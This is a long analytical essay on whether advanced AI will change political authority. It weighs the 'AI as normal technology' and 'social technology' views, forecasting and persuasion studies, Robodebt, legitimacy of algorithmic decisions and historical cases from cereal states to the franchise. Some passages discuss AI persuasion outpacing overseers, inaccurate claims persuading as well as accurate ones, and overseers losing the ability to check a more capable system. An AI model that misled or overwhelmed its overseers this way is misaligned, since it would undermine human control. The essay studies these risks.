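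Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which a growing share of human work consists of telling AI what to do and checking that it has done it. They point out that work has changed this much before. Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, and factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality. They also quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles twice a day, keep food cold, make repairs, deal with customers and fill in paperwork. Software that could drive on a motorway would still leave most of those tasks to the driver.

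Narayanan similarly divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and testing, delivering and answering for the result. AI is speeding up the coding, but he estimates that coding was only about a third of the job, and he thinks the other parts may be growing. He compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but remains in control.

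If this is right, rulers will still depend on large numbers of people, and AI will fail the first part of the test for a structural transformation. The crane comparison is awkward, though, because one operator can replace a gang of labourers. How much influence people keep would depend on whether a human still operates the system, how many people the checking requires, and how hard they are to replace.

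Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI mainly through market forces, with help from regulation, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. Self-driving cars support this expectation, since the safer companies have done better. They acknowledge that social media is a counterexample. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, the market did little to correct them, and regulators acted slowly. A gradual loss of political influence would resemble these harms much more than it would a car crash.

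By 2026 Narayanan was discussing this danger directly. He said that if AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, the consequences for human dignity and democratic government would be catastrophic, even if every system were aligned. Kulveit and colleagues would agree. Unlike them, he thinks people can prevent this future through policy and politics, though he expects that to be hard. He accuses those who treat it as inevitable of giving up before trying to prevent it.

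### Why a stronger model would not refute the view

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (September 2025) restated their thesis that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that a long chain of causes connects the two. This gives people many places to intervene. A diagnostic program that outperformed doctors in a laboratory would still have to get past medical device regulators, professional codes and the threat of malpractice suits before it could decide anybody's treatment. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a company can't remove them by improving its design.

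Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that anyone whom GPT-5 had converted to their view might not have understood it. They predict slow social change even if capabilities improve quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one is evidence about their view. They cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted AI's technical progress up to 2026 very accurately but, as he later conceded, mostly got its social effects wrong. One forecaster's record doesn't prove much, but it fits the claim that social effects are hard to predict from capabilities.

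Rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks would still count against this view, and Narayanan and Kapoor name the adoption rate as a key thing to watch. But adoption figures arrive late, when much of the change has already happened. They also want to build an early warning system that shows when AI agents have become capable enough to transform a particular field, at which point their claims about other barriers would face a harder test.

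A more serious problem is that the restated thesis is, in Narayanan and Kapoor's words, "a very weak claim," one they say many readers find almost tautological. A claim that nearly everyone accepts can't show by itself that drastic policies are unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues could accept the whole causal chain, since all the harm they describe comes from firms and governments using AI, but they doubt that competitors would take the opportunities to intervene. AI can also do harm before a company sells it. Developers use new models inside their own laboratories and test them on real networks, and regulators who watched only finished products would miss any damage done there.

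### "Unless and until"

In a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. This is narrower than his and Kapoor's 2025 claim that their account would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

The change is smaller than it looks. The original essay already made no prediction about what would follow the world it described. The authors also admitted in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement arrived. The keynote made that admission part of the main claim.

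Narayanan does not expect the exception to apply. He distinguishes recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none guarantees any of the others. A company could claim self-improvement if its model automatically tested thousands of small changes to its successor and kept those that worked. He thinks such a process could make AI much faster and cheaper without replacing the creativity of the world's hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. He also believes today's models are good enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people gradually remove the barriers to using them.

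He has narrowed the conditions under which the framework applies but has hardly changed his forecast. Someone can now accept the framework and still expect it to stop applying in 2028. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a discontinuity is coming and whether it would matter outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor have also said that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, which strengthens the case for preparing anyway.

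### Scott Alexander's objection

In a critique of *AI as Normal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the imminent-superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, was surprised that the essay barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, which he considers central. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the essay, answered that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system.

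Alexander also disputed their claim that people are already close to the best possible performance at some tasks, including forecasting. He replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody gained anything from making accurate probability forecasts, and he saw no reason why evolution should have stopped at exactly the maximum.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he was arguing from different premises. They had never attributed people's forecasting ability to biology, and they said better polling and training can raise the limit on accuracy. They argued that in forecasting, unlike in chess, a huge amount of fast calculation gives no decisive advantage, so trained people with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the available information.

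They are right that Alexander's argument about evolution doesn't address this claim. But their emphasis on tools creates another problem, because a person who may use any AI can always match the machine by copying its answer. What matters politically is whether the person adds anything to that answer. A minister who always does best by accepting the system's advice is in the same position as the chess player, and her authority is a formality. The predictions in the original essay can be tested because they allow people only "simple automated tools".

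The two camps published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, in November 2025.

### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident in this prediction when the humans worked in teams and had simple tools. They admitted that the prediction was not quite precise, because it was unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

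The best test so far comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, which in early 2026 compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the leading bots on the same 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win could have been luck. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. In an individual ranking, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

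The prediction therefore held, but only narrowly. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03. The questions were also broader than the prediction, covering technology, business and sport as well as geopolitics. One typical question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots did relatively well on numerical questions like that and worse on yes-or-no questions, the form most election forecasts take. Metaculus warns, however, that the samples were small.

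Both sides should have expected near-parity at this point. If people are already close to the limit, the bots will catch up and then stop improving; otherwise, the bots will pass them and keep improving. The next few tournaments should therefore be more informative than this one.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, is a weaker test. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an article on Alexander's blog, reported that in one season people took the top two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Simpler systems do worse. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus bot running on one of Anthropic's models finished 33rd in the Spring 2026 Cup, which put it in the top 3% overall but below the middle of the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions.

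Even an outright win for an AI in a Cup would not refute the prediction. A Cup has so few questions and so many entrants that the winner usually needs luck as well as skill, and beating individuals is easier than beating them as a team. Repeated wins against a professional team on geopolitical questions would be much stronger evidence against the prediction.

### The persuasion prediction

The essay made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Persuasion matters more to political authority than forecasting does, because a government's right to rule depends partly on what people believe and because anyone overseeing an AI system may have to judge what it tells them.

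*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

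In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

None of this meets the exact wording of the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey and often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection in 2025, when they dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. To refute them, an experiment would have to show that AI is clearly better than trained people at getting someone to do something really harmful to themselves, such as handing their savings to a stranger. That experiment would be hard to run ethically.

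But the results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more than they weaken the prediction as worded. Narayanan and Kapoor had given persuasion as an example of a task at which people are already near the limit, and had said that speed is irrelevant to most tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that speed and volume explained much of AI's advantage, which makes persuasion by text more like chess than the essay supposed. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants largely could not tell which claims were accurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

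Much of politics also doesn't require anyone to act against their own interest. Campaigns seek votes, and most voters can't calculate which party would leave them better off. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could shift to whoever can afford the best systems or, if everyone has them, to the companies that decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

The size of that shift is uncertain. Participants had agreed to the conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time. AI's effect on their opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again, typically ten months later. Its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. A campaign would probably have to keep talking to people, or reach them just before they voted.

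The results matter more directly for control. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI would be much easier if concerns about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, and the experiment makes it harder to believe that they are. An official who questions an AI system about its own work is in much the same position as the participants, facing more claims than she can check. But limiting how fast the system could write, a remedy of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, removed its advantage over the best human persuaders without changing its goals.

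## The view that AI is a new social institution, like markets and bureaucracies

AI can change what an official decides even if it isn't a superhuman persuader, for example when she reads an AI summary of a thousand letters instead of the letters themselves. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think changes like this deserve much of the attention that now goes to AGI. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people, as markets, bureaucracies and democracy were before it.

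The essay builds on an article in *Science* that they wrote with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argued that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and are not primarily intelligent agents.

### Compression and who loses by it

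Farrell and Shalizi's central idea is "coarse-graining", which means replacing something complicated with a simpler representation that keeps what seem to be its main features. Even macaques do this by exchanging signals of submission. The signals give the troop a rough record of who would beat whom, so no animal has to remember every fight. People in a village can keep track of one another through gossip, but a country of millions needs cruder and more impersonal methods.

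Prices, census categories and language models all summarize information and leave out detail. When frost ruins a coffee harvest in Brazil, the price rises and a café owner in Leeds buys less, though she may never hear about the frost. A woman who drives a taxi at night and nurses her mother by day may appear in the census as a taxi driver, which helps a ministry plan for taxi drivers but hides the nursing. A language model compresses an enormous body of text into statistical patterns, which it uses to produce new text. If someone asks it how tenants respond to eviction notices, it will probably describe what most tenants do and leave out what a few did in one town.

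Markets, bureaucracies and AI are all useful because they leave out detail, but somebody gains or loses by what they omit. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could purchase it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers at these grades. They mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain for the whole load to qualify for a more valuable grade, and kept the difference in price. The farmers felt robbed, but they struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain.

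AI could make this kind of complaint even harder. Developers train statistical models to perform well on average, which means accepting worse performance in rare cases. This hurts people in small groups, people who rarely appear in the training data, and people whose situation is new. The model's output may not show that it is unreliable in these cases. The Chicago farmers at least knew what the grades were, but researchers often can't name the categories that a language model uses internally.

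### The Long Industrial Revolution

Farrell and Shalizi see AI as the latest stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. They give as much weight to new ways of organising people as to steam and electricity, which histories of the period often focus on. These new ways included large bureaucracies, national markets, mass schooling and a press that let millions of strangers think of themselves as one public. They joke that the Industrial Revolution was the Singularity, the moment of runaway change that the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in the 1990s.

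The view that AI is like bureaucracy is less reassuring than the comparison with electricity. Governments adapted to electricity, but they consist partly of bureaucracies. If AI is comparable to bureaucracy, it would be surprising for political authority to stay the same.

Farrell and Shalizi reject the picture of AI as an agent in the making mainly because a language model is a statistical model of what people have written. Someone who uses one is dealing indirectly with the many people who wrote its training text, though it feels like a conversation with a machine. They add that people have long attributed intentions to things that have none, as when newspapers call markets nervous or citizens speak of a bureaucracy as if it wished them harm. Markets and bureaucracies can ruin people without wanting anything, and Farrell and Shalizi think AI can too.

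### Changing what officials know and decide

Farrell and Shalizi think enthusiasts for AI in government often misunderstand what officials do. These enthusiasts picture a bureaucracy as a chain that garbles orders as it passes them down, and they expect AI to carry out the leader's wishes exactly. Farrell and Shalizi draw on Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of administration, who observed that officials at every level have to choose between goals that can't be measured in a common unit. An American relief agency in the 1930s, for example, had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. A better model might have predicted the results of each policy more accurately, but it could not have calculated the right balance, because people disagreed about which goal mattered more.

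AI could still change political authority by changing what officials know. China's leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and the officials responded by manipulating the figures. If Beijing relied on AI reports instead, the same officials could write their documents to mislead the AI. Misleading reports contributed to a famine under Mao, when provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took grain based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Repression also leaves rulers with little data for predicting protests, because people are afraid to protest.

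Language models could also change how orders from above are interpreted. Farrell and Shalizi imagine a Chinese official asking a model how a broad economic strategy applies to the manufacture of ball bearings, a subject on which no leader has given instructions. The model, which would not need to be AGI, would produce a plausible answer, and the official might follow it. Whoever trained the model would then have helped to make policy, and so would an official clever enough to word the question to get the answer he wanted.

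AI also filters citizens' messages to government. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, whom Farrell and Shalizi quote, argues that AI is good at finding common themes in thousands of public comments but bad at noticing the one that describes a problem nobody had thought of. That comment may be the most valuable, and the person who wrote it would never know that no official had read it.

These changes only partly meet the test for a structural transformation, because they affect who makes binding decisions but the government still depends on its taxpayers and staff. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect. They predict very little else, and they concede that a complex description is often less useful than a simplified argument, though more likely to be accurate. Their view fits almost any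 outcome short of a sudden break, so it is more useful for deciding what to study than for predicting what will happen.

### AI and the American cuts of 2025

Farrell and Shalizi believe that expectations of AGI have already affected a government. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which set out to cut federal agencies and staff under Elon Musk. *Wired* reported that April that DOGE had put a college student in charge of using AI to rewrite regulations. Citing the magazine's reporting, Farrell and Shalizi write that DOGE applied language models to many open-ended tasks, often very badly.

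Their further claim, that speculation about AGI helped inspire the cuts, is an interpretation based on two pieces of evidence. First, one author asked a person close to DOGE whether dismissing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. The second piece of evidence comes from Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the administration's AI plan. In March 2025 he wrote that AI agents would let a chief executive's orders take effect in unison, and he noted that this was happening just as Republicans were arguing for a president with complete control of the executive branch.

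This shows that the idea was circulating near the people who made the cuts, but not that it caused them. Farrell and Shalizi themselves write that there were "many overlapping causes", and American conservatives wanted a smaller bureaucracy long before anyone expected AGI. Still, a mistaken belief about AI can change a government even without a working system. If even a few officials acted on the forecast, they removed staff whom no AGI had arrived to replace by late 2026.

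### Who decides a benefit claim?

Australia's Robodebt scheme showed how badly automated benefit decisions can go, even with very simple software. To find people who had been overpaid, the scheme spread each person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The scheme would average her income to A$500 a fortnight across the whole year, so she would appear to have hidden that amount while on benefits. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) write in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that the government progressively removed human review of the debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts proved unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission, which reported in 2023,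 to establish who was accountable.

The annual average was a coarse-graining that worked for people with steady jobs but not for those with irregular ones, who are more likely to need benefits. But officials had chosen it, and a critic could point to it. Suppose instead that an AI model trained on past decisions judges the student's claim. The agency and its supplier choose the data and the goal, but the model forms many of its own categories in training, so perhaps no minister or official chose the pattern that cost her the money.

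She would also find it harder to learn the reason for a decision. Anyone could check Robodebt's arithmetic by hand and see the mistake. A language model can write a fluent letter explaining why it refused her claim, but the letter may not describe what produced the refusal.

If she appeals, a second AI system might review the first. Engin and colleagues object that this adds a step to the chain of review but still leaves no person at the end who can take responsibility. An official might hear the appeal instead, but if he has four minutes and only the model's summary of her case, he will rarely have grounds to disagree with it.

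Finally, somebody has to be accountable for the decision. Engin and colleagues distinguish answerability from accountability. A system is answerable if auditors can examine its records and logic. Accountability requires a person or institution that others can punish, remove or overrule. An AI system might be more answerable than a tired clerk, but dismissing it would not punish it. The designer, the supplier, the agency and the supervising official can all blame one another.

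### Can decisions by AI be legitimate?

Engin and colleagues think governments can't legitimately delegate some decisions to AI, however good it becomes. Their "non-delegable core" covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible harm, or moral judgment that no rule can specify in advance. They give welfare decisions as an example. They argue that a human must take part in making these decisions, and that reviewing the results afterwards is not enough. They expect this requirement to become harder to meet as AI improves, because officials will find it harder to justify overruling a system that is usually right.

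They consider the objection that a good AI system could be more consistent than human officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept that these would be real improvements, but reply that better decisions don't make anyone accountable for them.

This reply establishes less than they need. Ministers have long been responsible for thousands of decisions they never saw, so accountability doesn't obviously require a human to decide each case. But the minister would lose a clerk who could notice that the student's case was odd and who could get into trouble for ignoring it. A government might keep most of that protection by letting software approve claims but allowing only a named official to refuse one. Claimants would benefit from the speed, and Engin and colleagues say that a state fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially help. But that arrangement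 would not reveal whether a model was approving too little for one group across millions of claims. Engin and colleagues also want an institution to monitor such patterns.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines the harder case in which citizens can't judge the decision-maker at all. Theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways, so citizens can follow the reasons for a decision, or at least tell whether it worked.

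Rost separates reasoning that people aren't allowed or equipped to see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes, is an example of the first kind. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, with warnings about their limitations, although the developer kept the method secret. Publishing the method would have solved that problem because it was a simple statistical model, but publication wouldn't help with reasoning beyond human understanding.

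Legislators may not follow a central bank's economic models, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually replace her. A weakness in one of these checks need not weaken the others. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, all of these checks would depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate its work, so they would tend to fail together.

Rost tested a hypothetical superintelligent authority, which had a limited mandate and was at least trying to fulfil it, against six requirements for acceptable government. It failed four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, the tendency of its mandate to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. The authority also could not justify itself to citizens in terms they understood, and citizens could not effectively contest its power. Rost thinks these last two failures call for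 new political theory.

One possible objection is that the result follows from defining the system as incomprehensible. Rost answers that the same requirements give mixed results for courts, central banks and other existing bodies. That shows the test isn't designed to fail every institution, but not that a real AI system would be incomprehensible. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies this kind of governance, accepts that the problem of justification could become solvable if the system's reasoning turned out to be hidden rather than incomprehensible.

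Benefit decisions shouldn't raise the deeper problem. A tribunal can understand the question of whether a student had a job in March, however the software answered it. Delegating such a decision to AI can therefore be legitimate if the claimant gets a reason that a person can check, and if someone has the time and authority to overturn a wrong decision and can lose their post for failing to. Rost's worry applies more to something like an AI system that sets economic policy, because the results might take decades to judge.

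### The charge that AGI is a distraction

Some critics think that even discussing such a system helps the companies that hope to build it. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation critical of large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It objects that the promise of a machine that can solve almost any problem can be used to justify almost any expense or harm. Eric Schmidt, for instance, dismissed concern about data centres' energy use by arguing that people won't coordinate to solve climate change, but AGI might solve it. The institute argues that the supposed race to AGI also attracts investment and gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that already affects people.

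Milton Mueller, a public policy professor at Georgia Tech, made a related case in "Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025). According to Georgia Tech's account of the article, he says that computer scientists often misjudge the social and political effects of technology because they are absorbed in how AI works. That is a fair warning about forecasts from AI laboratories, but it applies less to writers such as Dafoe, a political scientist, and MacAskill, a philosopher.

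The claim that AGI is an illusion has held up less well than the claim that it is a distraction. AI Now relied partly on a March 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Those researchers had not seen the systems of late 2026. Part of the dispute is now whether AGI is already here. A commentary in *Nature* declared that it was. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) replied that this was true only "if we squint".

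AI Now is right that companies profit from talk of AGI, but that doesn't make the talk false. Whether it crowds out regulation is an empirical question, and governments also have ordinary reasons not to act, such as lobbying and fear of losing business. AI Now also warns that AGI would further concentrate power in the few companies that control the data and computing, which is close to what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

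### The reply from the structural view

Someone who expects AGI to change political rule can answer that the AI systems of late 2026 no longer behave much like libraries or markets. Unlike a library or a market, the best models can be given tasks, and they can reportedly finish some that would take a person about a week. Farrell and Shalizi cite research suggesting that language models become increasingly incoherent the longer they reason, and that scaling won't readily solve this. The reported success on long tasks makes that research a weaker basis for dismissing the idea of AI as an agent.

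They weaken Farrell and Shalizi's account of bureaucracy less, because the models still do better when a computer can check the answer than when a person has to judge it. No computer can check whether an agency has struck the right balance between relief for the unemployed and economic recovery.

The structural view also doesn't depend on AI being an agent with its own aims. Showing that AI has no intentions would answer fears of rebellious machines, but not the arguments about coups and a gradual loss of influence, since both could happen even if the machines were obedient.

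Bureaucracy is the closest of Farrell and Shalizi's comparisons, because a ruler can give an office a goal and leave it to work out the steps. But an office is made up of people, who can leak a document, refuse an order or go on strike. If AI did their work, the ruler would still depend on engineers and suppliers to keep it running, but on far fewer people overall.

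## How earlier technologies changed political rule

Over the long run, several technologies have changed whom rulers depended on, who could make binding decisions, or both. Cereal farming, gunpowder, railways and factory work are four of the better-studied cases. People often cite earlier technologies to reassure others about AI. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, lists the fears that came with digital technology, from lost privacy to super-rich entrepreneurs, and concludes that the benefits have vastly outweighed the downsides and probably will again. That may be true of the past few decades, but the changes in political rule appear over a longer period.

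### Cereals and the first states

Wheat is easier to tax than cassava, a tropical root. Wheat ripens all at once, and a farmer has to cut it within a short period and store enough to last the year. A tax collector therefore knows when to come, and he can carry off the grain because it is compact and keeps for months. Cassava can stay in the ground until somebody wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest, so it is of little use to a distant ruler.

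Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that this difference explains why states arose in some farming regions and not in others. They think taxation came before the surplus. If a ruler takes part of the grain, the land supports fewer farmers, each of them produces more, and the ruler lives on the extra food. The older theory, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and this surplus fed rulers, officials and soldiers. Mayshar and colleagues object that the extra food should have led to more people and no lasting surplus, as it apparently did among hunter-gatherers whose methods also improved.

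They tested this in several ways, none of which they consider conclusive. One test rated 1,248 societies on a five-step scale, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Simply comparing grain growers with everyone else would have been misleading, because a ruler might have made people grow grain. So they used soil and climate data to estimate how many more calories cereals could yield than roots in each place. Cereal growing, as predicted from that advantage, was associated with more complex hierarchy. Land productivity itself was not, and societies that lived on roots had about as little hierarchy as societies that didn't farm.

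Another test used the crops that crossed the Atlantic after 1492. Hierarchy grew where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over roots, but not where they only made the land more productive. The researchers also compared 825 archaeological sites from before the arrival of farming with 3,309 later ones, and found that signs of complex societies became more common only where farming had probably begun with cereals.

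The main dispute is whether researchers can separate the effect of taxable crops from that of good land. Places that favour cereals over roots mostly have productive soil, and the correlation between the two measures is just under 0.8. In a replication with the same title, Cook, Duprey and colleagues treat the effect of cereals and the lack of an effect from productive land as separate claims to be checked. Mayshar and colleagues also admit that their statistics do not identify the mechanism. Villages may have needed leaders to run a shared granary, or grain may have encouraged trade that needed someone to enforce the law. Taxation is the most plausible link, but it remains an inference. The change took several thousand years, too long for anyone living through it to have seen it happening.

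### Gunpowder and the price of war

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war made states and states made war. Rulers who could not pay for armies lost territory to rulers who could, so those who survived had learned to tax. Medieval Europe is a difficulty for this argument, because its rulers fought constantly but built rather weak states.

Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, argue that war strengthened states only once money decided who won. Cannon could bring down in hours a fortress that had once withstood a year's siege, so engineers built thick earthen bulwarks faced in brick, which were extremely expensive. Firearms took training, so rulers began keeping permanent armies, which added to the expense. Before these changes, a full treasury mostly made a ruler a more attractive target. Afterwards, the ruler of a united country had good reason to centralize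 tax collection. The ruler of a divided country first had to fight or buy off his own nobles, and would probably still lose the war, so it could make sense to give up on centralizing.

Gennaioli and Voth studied 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Until 1650 the richer side won less than half the time. After that it won more often than its opponents, and was up to three times as likely to win when its advantage in revenue was large enough. Between 1500 and 1780, yearly tax per person in England rose from about 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages to 15.5, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell slightly. Poland's government raised half as much as England's at the start of the period and a twentieth as much at the end, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

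This evidence fits the theory but does not prove it. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking correlations, not identifying causes, and their main regression includes only 38 battles from before 1650, too few to show that money mattered less then. They also list ancient China among the places where frequent war did not build strong states. Many historians would disagree, since the Warring States period ended when Qin, a highly centralised kingdom, conquered China. *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a survey of quantitative research, likewise notes that Europe was not alone in developing such a capacity to tax.

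A ruler's need for money could also either increase or reduce the power of the people who paid. Gennaioli and Voth observe that stronger states often had stronger limits on the ruler, and England's Parliament gained power through its control of taxes. But after Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740, its salaried officials more than doubled the revenue there and suppressed the Estates, the assembly that had represented the region. Kulveit and colleagues think people have influence largely because institutions need them. Silesia is a counterexample, because the Prussian king badly needed its taxes but was able to collect them without the Estates' consent.

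### Railways and mass armies

Before railways, nobody could supply enough food to keep an army of a million men from starving. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) compiled the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways significantly increased army size in the nineteenth century, and that mass armies became less desirable once militaries could deliver explosives precisely from a distance. The era of the mass army therefore lasted little more than a century. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, usually considered the start of that era, sharply changed how many people states mobilised.

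The rival account gives more credit to politics. In 1793 the French revolutionary government declared a *levée en masse*, which put the whole nation at the service of the war. HistoryNet, a popular history site, argues that although this was incomplete and temporary, the idea that every citizen owed service made lasting mass armies possible, along with the administrative skill that governments later gained by running schools, post offices and police forces. Railways also can't explain why armies grew before the nineteenth century. Rouanet and Piano, citing Onorato and colleagues, write that the average army among western Europe's great powers had already doubled between the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The two accounts are compatible, because railways could carry conscripts to the front only if officials could find them and they were willing to go.

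Alesina, Reich and Riboni, in *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that when rulers replaced mercenaries with conscripts, they had to give ordinary people a reason to fight. Rulers provided more public services and took less for themselves. They also tried to make the population more alike, so that people would identify with the nation. Schools, for example, might educate conscripts' children while giving the government some control over what they learned.

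The end of the mass army removed one reason governments had needed their citizens. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and Americans kept the vote. This is some evidence that political rights can outlast one of the needs that helped produce them, but it is fairly weak because the government still depended on the same people to volunteer, work and pay taxes.

### Factory work and the vote

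During the nineteenth century, the rich men who controlled most Western governments gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a way to prevent revolution. Suppose workers fill the streets of a capital and the government promises them poor relief. They have no reason to trust the promise, because the government can cut the relief as soon as they go home. If it gives them the vote, they can defend the relief at the next election without another uprising. Industrial work made the threat of revolution more serious by bringing many workers together in towns, where they could organise.

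The timing of reform offers some support for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany were followed by reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) tested the theory more systematically for Europe between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government was, because its own reforms could have caused or prevented unrest at home. Their results supported the theory.

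A rival explanation is that people with money but no vote wanted a say in government to protect their property. A rich mill owner with no estate, for example, could lose his fortune to a government of landed aristocrats. If this is right, reform should be more likely where incomes are unequal, because new industrial fortunes increase inequality, and less likely where a few families own the land. Statistical comparisons across countries have found both patterns. The two explanations may apply to different reforms. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 mostly helped the middle class, and working men gained the vote later. Neither explanation accounts very well for women gaining the vote.

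Britain took almost a century to get from the 1832 Reform Act to equal voting rights for men and women in 1928. Elsewhere, such gains were sometimes reversed. In a companion paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that because democracy tends to redistribute wealth, it gives the rich a motive for a coup, especially in very unequal societies.

### Radio, electricity and opposite regimes

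Some technologies changed politics without favouring one kind of ruler. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt gave the first of the radio talks in which he explained his policies to American voters. That summer the Nazi government introduced a cheap radio set so that more Germans would hear its propaganda. Risse, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, draws on a distinction by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner thought that some devices can support quite different patterns of power depending on how people design them, as roads can connect a neighbourhood or cut it off. Radio is also a technology of this kind. Winner thought that other devices more or less require a particular pattern, such as the atomic bomb, which no society can safely leave outside a strict chain of command.

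Electricity transformed production, although factories took decades to reorganise around it. Governments as different as Lenin's and Roosevelt's made electrification a national project. Electricity had little direct effect on who ruled, probably because rulers still needed much the same people. Electrified factories still employed workers, who could strike, and ministries still employed clerks. The indirect effects were larger, since radio needed electricity, but they did not consistently favour one kind of government.

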